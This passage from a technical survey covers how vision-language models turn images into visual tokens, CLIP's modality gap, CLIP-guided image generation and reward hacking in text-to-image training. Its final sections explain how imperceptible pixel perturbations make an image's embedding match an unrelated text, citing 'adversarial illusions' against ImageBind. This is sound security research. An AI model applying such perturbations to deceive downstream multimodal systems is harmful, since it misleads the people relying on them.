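Simple projectors have largely replaced more complex ways of feeding image vectors into a language model. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), early systems relied heavily on cross-attention or special connecting modules, while recent ones increasingly map image features straight into the language model's token space.

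The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes how Alibaba's model uses an image encoder that starts from SigLIP 2's weights and receives further training on images of varying resolution. A two-layer projector merges each block of 2 × 2 patch vectors into one visual token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches and produces 1,024 visual tokens. Qwen3.5 also has an image encoder, with 24 layers in the two-billion-parameter version according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026).

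Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which adds visual information at several layers of the language model as well as at the input. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the name covers different designs. The original DeepStack adds close-up crops of the image, which on square photographs carry four times as many tokens as the main view. Qwen3-VL instead adds vectors for the same patches from earlier layers of the encoder, which adds no tokens or resolution. The benefit is uncertain. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares ten scores with and without DeepStack. Five were higher with it, four were lower and one was the same, and the developers left DeepStack out of their model.

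Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers five models. Four of them have a frozen image encoder with 150 or 550 million parameters, and a setting caps the visual tokens per image at between 70 and 1,120. The fifth, with 12 billion parameters, has no image encoder, so the language model itself has to do all the processing that an encoder would otherwise do. The model takes raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels, multiplies the 6,912 numbers in each by a single matrix, and adds information about the patch's position.

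This model scored 69.1% on MMMU-Pro, compared with 52.6% for the 4.5-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and 73.8% for the 26-billion-parameter one. It also falls between those two models on most text-only tests, so its image score is about what one would expect for its size. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure exactly how much removing the encoder affects performance. Still, an assistant can evidently handle images well without any component trained to match pictures with captions.

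Developers of closed models publish much less about their designs. For example, Google DeepMind's list of leading models leaves the type and number of parameters blank for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Research on visual tokens therefore relies on open models, and its findings may not apply to the most widely used assistants.

### Do visual tokens resemble words?

If a projector translated patches into words, the visual token for a dog's face would lie near the word vector for "dog". One way to test this is to list the word vectors closest to each visual token. Another method, the logit lens, takes a visual token's vector at some layer and converts it into word probabilities, using the calculation the model normally applies to the last layer's output.

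Krojer and colleagues argue that both methods use the wrong comparison. A word's vector in the input table is the same in every sentence, but its vectors inside the language model also depend on the context. Their method, LatentLens, runs about three million image descriptions through the language model and stores each word's vectors from several layers, up to a limit per token. It then finds the stored vectors closest to a visual token. For a patch showing part of a church tower, one of the closest was the vector for "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower with clocks.

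For each of the three methods, GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words for a patch described the patch, something related to it or something elsewhere in the image. On average across 15 VLMs, at least one word fit for 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 32% with the table of word vectors and 24% with the logit lens. Its judgments agreed substantially with human ratings on 1,020 examples.

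The test is lenient, because any one of five words can count and the word need not refer to the patch itself. LatentLens also has an advantage because all its candidate words come from image descriptions. The result also varies between models. The averages for two large models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, were only 33% to 35%, although the paper's abstract claims that most visual tokens are interpretable in every model studied.

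Fan and colleagues used a much stricter test. For each visual token inside the boxes drawn around labelled objects in COCO photographs, they checked whether the object's exact label was among the five nearest word vectors. About 2% of these tokens passed at the language model's input, and about 10% passed after the seventh layer. Few visual tokens are close to the name of the object they show, though many are close to words related to the picture.

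Some visual tokens seem to carry no information about the image. In LLaVA-1.5, Fan and colleagues found that about 40% were nearly identical across images. Removing the largest group of these, about 30% of all tokens, raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

### At which layer do they become readable?

Visual tokens tend to resemble text vectors from a language model's middle layers, even before the model has processed them. Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with stored text vectors from different layers. When they connected SigLIP's encoder to OLMo-7B, the visual tokens at the input were mostly closest to text vectors from layer 8. When they used Qwen2-7B instead, visual tokens from every layer were closest to text vectors from layer 16.

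Fan and colleagues found further evidence by retraining LLaVA-1.5 so that visual tokens skipped the early layers. The average score was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5, slightly better than the usual model's 52.7, and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. The projector apparently produces vectors that already resemble partly processed text, which may be why they look so unlike language when compared with the input table.

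The answer also depends on the measuring method, as Lee and colleagues showed with a picture of a dog on grass. With the logit lens, the dog's patches began to read as "dog" only in the middle layers of GLM-5.2. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses gradients to estimate how a small change to a vector at a given layer would affect the final score for "dog". With this lens, the same patches read as "dog" from layer 12 of 78. The logit lens doesn't account for what the remaining layers do, so it can miss information that is present in another form. A simple classifier could also separate objects from background using the projector's output alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that the encoder and projector supply the concepts, and that the language model mostly translates them into its own vocabulary. But separating an object from its background is easier than naming it, so the classifier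 supports only part of this conclusion.

They also measured the cosine between the average visual token and the average text token. It was 0.02 when the tokens entered the language model, 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. The two averages therefore start almost perpendicular, yet the language model can still use the image. The high cosine in later layers doesn't mean that individual patches match individual words, since a direction shared by all tokens could produce most of it.

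In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) found no single layer at which visual information becomes readable. They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the colours, materials and shapes of objects. In Qwen2.5-VL, information about materials was already clear in the early layers, while information about colours and objects rose sharply near the final layer. In LLaVA, information about objects increased more gradually.

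An encoder doesn't need any training on text to produce readable visual tokens. Three of the encoder and language model pairs that Krojer and colleagues trained used DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and most of their visual tokens were readable with LatentLens. Training an encoder to match images with text evidently does help an assistant, though. The DINOv2 systems wrote worse captions, averaging 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for those with CLIP or SigLIP encoders. The STEP3-VL-10B team found that a language model learned slowly from DINOv3, and chose an encoder trained with language.

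### Swapping image vectors for text vectors

Experiments that give a language model the single vector from a dual encoder involve both kinds of alignment. If CLIP's image and text vectors were interchangeable, a model trained to use text vectors could use image vectors too. *I can't believe there's no images!* (Gu, Clark and Kembhavi, 2022) tested this with a method called CLOSE.

During training, CLIP's frozen text encoder turns a caption into one vector. A linear layer converts this vector into four vectors of the right length for a small language model, T5, which learns to write a caption, answer a question or decide whether a statement follows from the description. At test time, CLIP's image encoder supplies the vector instead, although the language model received no image vectors during training.

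The modality gap makes this difficult, because an image and its own caption had an average cosine of 0.26, lower than the 0.35 between two unrelated captions. To prepare the language model for the change from text vectors to image vectors, Gu and colleagues added random noise to the text vectors during training and then rescaled them to length 1. With the paper's standard setting and CLIP's 768-number vectors, a noisy text vector would have a cosine of only about 0.41 with the original. The language model therefore learned from vectors almost as far from the original caption vector as an image vector would be.

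The table compares three ways of training the model. CIDEr scores a caption higher when it shares phrases with captions people wrote for the same picture, and rarer phrases count more.

| Training input | Captions (CIDEr) | Whether a statement follows | Questions answerable from captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text vectors without noise | 16.4 | 68.2% | 59.8% |
| Text vectors with noise | 80.5 | 75.9% | 62.9% |
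| Image vectors | 113.2 | 77.7% | 67.9% |

Without noise, the model wrote very poor captions but could still do much of the other two tasks. With noise, it came within two points of the image-trained model at judging statements. Choosing among a few answers probably requires less precise information from the vector than writing a whole caption.

Noise helped far more than its effect on distance would suggest, so Gu and colleagues also moved the text vectors in other ways during training. All the versions below include noise, with its strength tuned for captioning:

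| Further change to the text vectors | Average cosine of image and caption | Captions (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 94.4 |
| Shift toward the images | 0.62 | 92.8 |
| Shift away from the images | −0.10 | 84.3 |
| Linear map learned from web captions | 0.75 | 81.8 |
| Noise modelled on image–caption differences in COCO | 0.62 | 106.5 |

The linear map brought captions closest to their images but gave the worst results in the table. The best version used noise that imitated how real images differ from their captions. A language model can learn to ignore a constant offset, but it has to be trained to handle the ways image vectors vary.

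In *The Geometry of Compromise*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap with a smaller version of CLIP and a GPT-2 model trained on text vectors. When they fed it image vectors directly, its captions scored a CIDEr of 0.210. Their scale appears to be 100 times smaller than Gu and colleagues', so this corresponds to about 21 on Gu's, close to the 16.4 for CLOSE without noise. Subtracting each modality's average removed 97% of the distance between the averages but raised the score only to 0.227.

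Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned CLIP to make the arrangement of the images match that of the texts. They measured the mismatch by subtracting the averages and then taking 1 minus the cosine between each image and its caption. The strongest version reduced the mismatch from 0.685 to 0.392 and raised CIDEr to 0.356, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.6% to 52.6%.

They call the remaining mismatch a near-perfect predictor of caption quality. That holds among versions of their own method, but AlignCLIP has less mismatch than the original CLIP and a much lower CIDEr score of 0.112. If the scales are comparable, even their method's best captions scored well below those from CLOSE with noise. The systems used different models, so the comparison isn't fair, but training the language model to tolerate the mismatch looks at least as promising as removing it.

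### From a similar vector to an answer

A photograph's similarity to a caption in CLIP doesn't determine what an assistant built on CLIP's encoder will say about the photograph, partly because most such assistants don't use the vector that CLIP compares with captions. Many encoders compute that vector from an extra token that represents the whole image. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* describes a set-up that follows LLaVA in discarding this token and passing only the patch vectors to the language model. The contrastive loss shapes those patch vectors only indirectly, because it never compares them with captions.

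The language model can also fail to use the visual information it receives. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of an assistant that calls a red traffic light green. They trained a simple classifier to detect the correct information in the visual tokens as they passed through the language model, to measure how often it was present when an assistant made such a mistake. The classifier found evidence for both the object and its correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. A more cautious calculation that allows for classifier mistakes gives at least 77.5% and 61.0%.

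Increasing the attention that text tokens paid to the relevant part of the image corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier had found the evidence and 12% of the others, which supports the diagnosis. But most errors in both groups remained, so they are hard to fix even when the object's location is known.

Images can make answers worse. One BLINK task asks which of two points on a surface is darker. Lee and colleagues' system got 28.4% right with the image, 14.1 percentage points less than without it. They think the model drew wrong conclusions from the visual information.

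The whole-image vector and the patch vectors come from the same encoder and share most of its layers, so a change to the pixels that moves one will usually move the other. The change may also affect the assistant's answer, but researchers have to test the assistant itself to find out, because the image's similarity to a text in CLIP can't show this.

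## How is an image's vector moved toward a text, and what is that good for?

There are three ways to raise the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and a target text's embedding. Adjusting the encoder's weights produces a new encoder that gives the same picture a different embedding. Adjusting the embedding directly produces a new list of numbers and leaves both the encoder and the picture unchanged. Adjusting the picture while keeping the encoder fixed produces a new image.

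### Turning one vector toward another

With a fixed target text, the usual loss is

L = 1 − cos(u, v)

where u is the image's embedding and v is the text's. The loss is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at a right angle. Unlike the contrastive loss, it has no repulsion, so it is a poor way to train an encoder but can be used with a frozen one.

If u and v both have length 1, the cosine rises fastest along the sphere in the direction

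g = v − (u · v)u

The vector v has a part along u and a part perpendicular to u. Moving u along its own direction would only change its length, which doesn't affect the cosine, so the formula subtracts the first part. The remaining part is tangent to the sphere at u and points along the shortest route over the surface to v.

The invented vectors for the dog photograph and the caption "a photo of a cat", scaled to length 1, give

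(0.67, −0.67, 0.33) − 0.44 × (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) ≈ (0.37, −0.81, 0.04)

Adding half of g to the photograph's vector and rescaling the result to length 1 gives (0.78, −0.07, 0.63). The angle to the cat caption falls from 64 to 39 degrees, and the cosine rises from 0.44 to 0.77. The cosine with "a photo of a dog" drops from 0.89 to 0.68, so the cat caption is now the nearest. The length of g is the sine of the angle between u and v, so it shrinks as u approaches v. Repeated small steps bring u arbitrarily close to v.

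When changing an image, we can't set u directly and can only change the pixels. The chain rule carries g back through the encoder to give a rate of change for each pixel. But an image consists of far more numbers than its embedding, so many different pixel changes would turn u in the same way, and g does not favour the ones that look like a cat.

### Adapting an encoder

Changing the weights is useful when an encoder is weak in a specialist field, such as satellite imagery. A developer with captioned images from that field can continue the contrastive training on them. Targeted data can make a large difference, as it did when CLIP was fine-tuned on negated captions, although that helped it with a type of sentence rather than a specialist field.

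But new weights affect every image, so accuracy outside the field can fall, as it probably did when Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO. Similarly, when training the image generator Stable Diffusion, developers usually freeze its CLIP text encoder to avoid degrading it, according to *MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts* (2025).

### Guiding a generator with a text

Most early attempts to make pictures with CLIP changed the picture through a second network, a generator. The best-known editing system is StyleCLIP, from 2021. It uses StyleGAN, a generator that turns a vector w into a realistic picture of one kind of thing, such as a face. To edit a photograph, a program first finds the vector w₀ that reproduces it. As Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *StyleCLIP*, the program then looks for a w that minimises

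1 − cos(image embedding of G(w), text embedding) + a × |w − w₀| + b × (1 − face similarity)

G(w) is the generated picture, and the numbers a and b set how much the last two terms count. The first term pulls the picture toward a text such as "curly hair". The second keeps w near its starting point, and the third uses a face recognition network to keep the person recognisable. Without these two terms, the program could replace the person with somebody else who has curly hair.

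This search takes over a minute and a half for each edit, so Patashnik and colleagues developed two faster methods:

| Method | Preparation | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|
| New search for each picture and text | none | 98 seconds |
| Network trained for one text | 10 to 12 hours for each text | 0.075 seconds |
| One direction per text, used for all pictures | 4 hours, once | 0.072 seconds |

The last method works because a given text turned out to change different faces in much the same way. For each of eight texts, StyleCLIP compared the changes to w that the trained network made for different faces, and the average cosine similarities were between 0.73 and 0.84. StyleCLIP therefore takes the difference between two text embeddings, as for the snow direction, and translates it into a single direction for StyleGAN.

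StyleGAN can only make the kind of picture it was trained on. VQGAN-CLIP, which became public in April 2021, uses a more general generator and can start from random values or an existing picture. In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate how well pictures matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, and the best of its three competitors averaged 3.3. The test had only 12 prompts, which the researchers chose themselves, and the competitors included public versions of GLIDE that were much smaller than OpenAI's full model. But the raters saw the best of five pictures from each competitor and an unselected one from VQGAN-CLIP. VQGAN-CLIP took 188 seconds per picture, compared with 10 to 16 seconds for the others on the same graphics processor.

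GLIDE is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a picture over many steps. CLIP can guide it too: at every step, the program shifts the half-finished picture slightly in the direction that increases its similarity to the text. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared this with classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use CLIP. The diffusion model itself predicts the noise twice, once with the caption and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

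noise estimate = e(no caption) + s × (e(caption) − e(no caption))

At s = 1 this is the prediction with the caption, and at s = 3 the caption has three times as much influence. Human judges preferred the pictures made this way to the CLIP-guided ones, for realism and for how well they matched the caption.

Crowson and colleagues' raters had the opposite preference, scoring the CLIP-guided version of GLIDE at 3.3 and the classifier-free version at 2.3. They rated only how well the images matched the text, on 12 prompts, and the images came from a public model that OpenAI had trained on filtered data. Nichol and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to the full-size model, and many later systems adopted classifier-free guidance.

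### The prior in DALL-E 2

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, from 2022, changed the role of the shared space. Instead of using CLIP to correct a picture step by step, it predicted the embedding that the finished picture should have. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, divide the task between two networks:

P(x | y) = P(z | y) × P(x | z, y)

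Here y is the caption, z is a CLIP image embedding and x is the picture. The first network, the prior, generates a plausible z for the caption. The second, the decoder, is a diffusion model that turns z into a picture. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that the design is also known as unCLIP because it generates images from image embeddings, the reverse of what CLIP does.

The prior predicts an image embedding from the caption for the decoder to use. It is needed because the decoder learned from image embeddings, and the modality gap puts CLIP's text embeddings in another region. A caption also fits many different pictures but has only one text embedding. Training uses real image-caption pairs. It adds noise to a picture's embedding, and the prior has to recover the original from the noisy version and the caption. The loss is the squared distance between the prior's prediction and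 the true embedding.

To measure how much this helps, Ramesh and colleagues compared small test models by FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones (lower is better). The system with a prior scored 7.99. Giving its decoder the text embedding directly raised the score to 16.55. A decoder trained on text embeddings from the start scored 9.16, so most of the increase came from giving the decoder a kind of vector it hadn't been trained on. People preferred the system with a prior to the text-trained decoder 57.0% of the time for realism and 53.1% for matching the caption. The margin of error was 3.1 points on each, so the second preference is barely distinguishable from a tie.

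The decoder also makes it possible to edit an image by rotating its embedding. To turn a winter landscape into an autumn one, a program subtracts the embedding of a winter caption from that of an autumn caption and scales the difference to length 1. It then rotates the image's embedding toward this vector along the sphere, and the decoder generates an image from the result. Ramesh and colleagues typically stop between a quarter and half of the way. If the two vectors start at a right angle, the edited embedding has a cosine of 0.92 with the original after a quarter of the rotation and 0.71 after half.

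They also used the decoder to examine the apple with an "iPod" label, which their CLIP model misclassified too. From the picture's embedding, the decoder still mostly drew apples and never drew an iPod. An embedding can therefore be closest to the wrong text and still hold plenty of information about what is in the picture. But the decoder often mixed up which object had which colour, as one would expect if CLIP's embeddings are roughly sums of concepts.

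### Optimising the embedding without a prior

Training a prior takes a lot of compute, but the loss at the start of this section can be used to avoid needing one. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (Dell'Erba and Bagdanov, 2025) adapts a form of modality inversion for this purpose. The method starts from random vectors and adjusts them until the resulting image embedding is as similar as possible to the text embedding. A ready-made decoder, Kandinsky 2.2, then generates the image.

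They compared this with a trained prior called ECLIPSE and with simply giving the decoder the text embedding. They also tried two additions to the loss, one that keeps the embedding close to the overall distribution of real image embeddings and another that pulls it toward the single real image closest to the text. The score in the last column comes from a benchmark that mostly checks whether the right objects, colours and positions are present:

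| Source of the embedding | Cosine with the text | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prior | about 0.65 | 0.410 |
| Text embedding itself | 1 | 0.457 |
| Optimised | about 0.93 | 0.450 |
| Optimised, kept near the overall distribution | about 0.80 | 0.389 |
| Optimised, pulled toward the closest real image | about 0.88 | 0.415 |

Without the additions, the optimised embedding and the pictures decoded from it ended up close to the text embedding. The pictures had the requested content and scored higher on the benchmark than the trained prior's, but looked less realistic. Both additions made the pictures look better and lowered the score. When the pull toward the overall distribution was too strong, the decoder produced a similar generic room for every prompt. Dell'Erba and Bagdanov judged realism from sample pictures, not a study with human raters, so the size of the visual difference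 is uncertain. The cosines are clearer evidence that the vector that best matches the text isn't the one a real picture would have.

### What generators do now

StyleCLIP, VQGAN-CLIP, the original GLIDE and DALL-E 2 are now mainly of historical interest. Diffusion models and their close relatives dominate image generation, and they generally take the text as an input throughout training. Stable Diffusion, for instance, uses the outputs of CLIP's text encoder at each denoising step, but doesn't need to measure how similar the image is to the prompt. Several newer open generators encode the prompt with a language model, alongside CLIP's text encoder or instead of it.

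Research on image generators still uses contrastive losses. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) presents DREAM, a model that uses CLIP's loss to train its image encoder, while a separate decoder receives the text and produces the picture. Direct optimisation is also still used in some fields where no large set of training pictures exists. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) describes holding the text fixed and updating a blank canvas to raise its CLIP similarity to the text, an approach widely used by artists and designers.

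Developers also use scores similar to CLIP's to fine-tune finished generators. They train the generator to make pictures that a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences, scores highly. Several popular reward models, including HPS and PickScore, are CLIP models fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures, as *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) points out. Fine-tuning the generator changes its weights once, so users don't have to wait for a new search with every prompt.

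### Pictures of what an encoder associates with a phrase

Researchers can also use optimised pictures to study the encoder. If they start from random noise and search for a picture that matches a phrase, whatever appears must come from the encoder's associations and the restrictions on the search, because it was not in the starting image.

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, made 100 pictures this way for the phrase "A successful student in university". A second CLIP model, choosing between "man" and "woman", labelled 98% of them as men. When the phrase specified a male or female student, more than 99% of the labels matched. The model labelled most pictures for "nurse" and "midwife" as women, and most for "firefighter" and "mechanic" as men.

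This is good evidence that CLIP links the neutral phrase more closely to men, but 98% overstates how strong the link is. The search maximizes the score, so even a slight advantage for male features could make nearly every picture male. The second CLIP model may have a similar bias, which would affect its labels. Kazemi and colleagues warn that such associations may not appear when CLIP is used for ordinary classification.

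In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the same technique inside a VLM assistant, Google's open model Gemma 3 4B. They recorded the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of the language model and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words, to remove what all words have in common. They then searched for an image whose visual tokens, when averaged at that layer and similarly corrected, gave a similar vector. Finally, they asked GPT-5, which played no part in the search, to name what the image showed.

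At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations when the researchers told it which category to choose from. Guessing among the four seasons would be right about a quarter of the time. Without this hint about the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals.

The finding still fits poorly with the claim that images and words first become comparable in the middle layers. It fits better with Lee and colleagues' view that the encoder and projector supply many of the concepts. But the test can only confirm a match, not rule one out. If the picture is unrecognisable, the search may have failed to find a better one, so the low results for other categories are weak evidence of how Gemma represents them.

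### Why a higher score can mean a worse picture

According to *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025), a program that can change every pixel independently typically produces an image whose embedding matches the target almost perfectly but which looks like meaningless noise to a person. If the program starts from a photograph and is allowed only tiny changes, it can produce an adversarial image.

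Training does little to prevent this. The encoder learns to tell apart the captions of real pictures, so its scores for images unlike any photograph are a by-product. A photograph and its caption usually have a cosine of about 0.3. Searching for a much higher cosine leads to images unlike those in the training data, where the score is least reliable. Readable pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, so most of the high-scoring images are likely to be unreadable.

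Practical methods therefore restrict the search. StyleCLIP and VQGAN-CLIP search only among pictures their generators can make, and CLIPDraw, also from 2021, arranges pen strokes. Even with a generator, Crowson and colleagues found that searches without further constraints often left patches of unwanted texture, so they added a penalty that keeps the generator's input vector small. Kazemi and colleagues penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also require the picture to match the text after random shifts and colour changes, because a picture of a real object would still match but a fragile pattern might not.

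Fort and Whitaker restrict the picture without using a generator. They build it as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour to full resolution, and adjust all the layers together so that broad shapes can develop alongside fine detail. In their example, optimising the pixels without restriction gives noise. Random alterations and several encoders add some structure, and the layers turn this into a recognisable scene. They also discourage written words, since CLIP would otherwise give a high score to a picture that spells out its caption. Their evidence is a selection of pictures, and they acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the layers work so well. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that such pictures are clearer with encoders that have been made robust to perturbations.

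These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Cosine similarity is useful for ranking existing pictures because, among real photographs, a higher score usually means a better match. Optimisation makes the score unreliable because it finds the exceptions, images that score highly without matching the text well.

Training on human preferences hasn't removed the problem. Researchers call it reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimising an imperfect substitute for a goal until performance on the goal gets worse. In a *Pref-GRPO* (2025) experiment, a generator's score from the reward model HPSv2 rose throughout training, but the pictures became badly oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. With another reward model,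 the pictures drifted toward an unnatural dark style.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) observes that reward models can give too much weight to bright light, high contrast and sharp detail, and a generator can learn to add these whether or not the prompt calls for them. Stopping training early limits this, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that it doesn't remove the cause. *Pref-GRPO* instead rewards an image for winning comparisons with others made from the same prompt, so a tiny difference in score no longer becomes a large training signal. It reports much more stable training, although the comparisons still come from an imperfect model of what people like.

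## Why can an image that looks unchanged match an unrelated text?

A photograph of a dog can look unchanged and still have an embedding closest to "a photo of a teapot". An encoder combines the effects of more than 100,000 pixel values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the embedding. An ordinary photograph is also only slightly closer to its own caption than to an unrelated one, so even a modest change in the embedding can alter which caption is closest.

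### How tiny changes add up

The best-known explanation of the joint effect comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They start with the simplest possible model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the image, w the list of weights and η the change to the pixels, then

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

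Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The score rises most if every value with a positive weight goes up by ε and every value with a negative weight goes down by ε. All n changes then push the score the same way, and the total rise is

w · η = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. How visible the change is depends mostly on ε, which stays the same however many pixels the image has. The effect on the score grows with n.

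Suppose an image has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight has a size of 0.001. Changing one value by a single brightness level, 1/255, moves the score by about 0.000004. If every value changes by one level and all the changes move the score in the same direction, it moves by 0.59. If each value goes up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.0015, nearly 400 times less.

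This is why camera noise seldom changes a label, although it may alter the pixels more than a deliberate perturbation does. For the same reason, training on random noise does little to protect a network against deliberate perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits, adding one of two kinds of random noise to the training images. These networks misclassified 86% and 90% of deliberately perturbed digits, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

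An image encoder is far more complicated than a weighted sum, but for a small enough change, the pixels' contributions to the cosine still add up in approximately the same way, with the gradient of the cosine with respect to the pixels replacing w. ImageBind, Meta's encoder that places images, text, sound and other inputs in one space, takes images of this size and produces embeddings of 1,024 numbers (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024, *Unaligning Everything*). To raise the cosine with some text by 0.2, each pixel value has to contribute just over one millionth on average.

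### Objections to the linear argument

Having many pixels isn't enough to make a model vulnerable. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that in experiments, linear classifiers don't always have the weakness, although the argument fits them best. The effect of a perturbation matters only in comparison with the lead it has to overcome. If the lead on ordinary images grows with the number of pixels too, a larger image is no easier to perturb. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the condition exact. To change a linear classifier's answer, the perturbation must be slightly longer than

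|w · x| / |w|

so small perturbations are enough when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector.

A second objection is that deep networks aren't linear, even over short distances. The linear argument assumes that the original image and the perturbed one lie on the same linear piece of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by finding exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next along a line. It found significantly more switches in the direction of a deliberate perturbation than in a random direction, which refutes the argument in its strict form. But a function made of many short pieces can still rise steadily, so small changes can add up without the network being linear.

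Another explanation is that the perturbation adds faint but genuine signs of a teapot, which the encoder correctly associates with teapots. Some patterns that people can't see, or don't notice, do help to tell categories apart, and researchers call them non-robust features. As evidence, *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* describes how a classifier trained entirely on perturbed images can learn to recognise real categories. This explanation is compatible with the linear argument, which explains how faint signs can outweigh an obvious dog but not what those signs are.

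### Measuring the angles

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, measured how close a perturbed image can get to an unrelated text. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet, paired each with a random label in a sentence such as "A photo of a teapot", and perturbed the pixels to raise the cosine in ImageBind's space. The table gives their average cosines, with the angles that correspond to them:

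| Image and text | Average cosine | Angle | Images that received this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and its true label | 0.288 | 73° | 67% |
| Photograph and a random label | 0.089 | 85° | 0% |
| The same random pairs, smallest pixel limit | 0.574 | 55° | 93% |
| The same random pairs, standard pixel limit | 0.955 | 17° | 100% |

The smallest limit allowed each pixel value to change by one brightness level out of 255. The images were still much closer to the random labels than photographs normally are to their correct labels. They also received the chosen label 93% of the time, while ordinary photographs received the correct one 67% of the time.

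Thermal images are a rough test of the linear argument because they have one value per pixel instead of three. At the standard limit, their average cosine with the wrong label reached only 0.42. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having fewer values to change may be part of the reason. But ImageBind uses a separate encoder for thermal images, and even the true pairs had an average cosine of 0.076, so the difference could easily have another cause.

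### Twelve degrees

A true label is only about 12 degrees closer to its photograph than a random label is. In AudioCLIP, the second encoder Zhang and colleagues tested, the difference was between 4 and 5 degrees.

We can estimate how far an embedding has to turn before its label changes by applying the textbook formula to the embedding instead of the pixels. Let x be the photograph's embedding, t the true label's and v the random label's, all of length 1. The photograph matches the random label better than the true one when x · (v − t) is above zero. This value starts at 0.089 − 0.288, or about −0.2. If the two labels have a cosine of 0.5 (an assumed value), then v − t has length 1, so x is 0.2 away from the boundary between the labels and has to turn 11 or 12 degrees to reach it. If the labels are more similar, with a cosine of 0.8, the turn is about 18 degrees. In practice the photograph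 also has to match the random label better than every other label on the list, which may require a slightly larger turn.

Ordinary editing can turn an embedding at least as far. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.97 (an angle of about 14 degrees) between a photograph and its mirror image, and 0.75 (about 41 degrees) between a photograph and a blurred copy. But the direction of the turn matters much more than its size, as it does for the pixels. A mirrored photograph of a dog normally keeps its label because mirroring doesn't turn the embedding toward any particular label. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a 14-degree turn in a random direction typically brings the embedding less than 0.01 closer to a boundary 0.2 away.

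### Places that photographs don't reach

A perturbed image and its target text are 17 degrees apart, much closer than any ordinary photograph is to its caption. Contrastive training doesn't require such closeness, because the loss is already near zero once an image is modestly more similar to the right caption than to the others. This leaves a large region around each text without any photographs, and perturbed images can land there.

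In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) measured perturbed images that Zhang and colleagues had released. The images' average cosine with the target was 0.72 instead of 0.955, possibly because they came from a different run. The cosine between a perturbed image and its original was 0.11. The two images look the same, but their embeddings are 84 degrees apart, almost as far as those of a photograph and a random label.

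The embedding also turns about twice as far as necessary. An embedding that starts 85 degrees from the target and ends 44 degrees from it (a cosine of 0.72) needs to turn only 41 degrees. The pixel changes evidently also push the embedding in other directions, which a search that rewards only closeness to the target does not penalize.

The perturbed picture still shows the dog. When Zhang and colleagues gave the perturbed images to a separate classifier, it identified 77% of them correctly, compared with 85% of the originals, and never chose the target label. But when a generator drew pictures from the perturbed images' ImageBind embeddings, the classifier assigned 64% of those pictures to the target label. For unperturbed photographs, only 42% of the generated pictures matched the photograph's own label.

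Ramesh and colleagues' generator, by contrast, still drew apples from the embedding of the apple labelled "iPod". The altered image's embedding seems to have lost most of the original content, since none of the drawings made from it matched the original label. Any program that receives only this embedding would have difficulty detecting the alteration.

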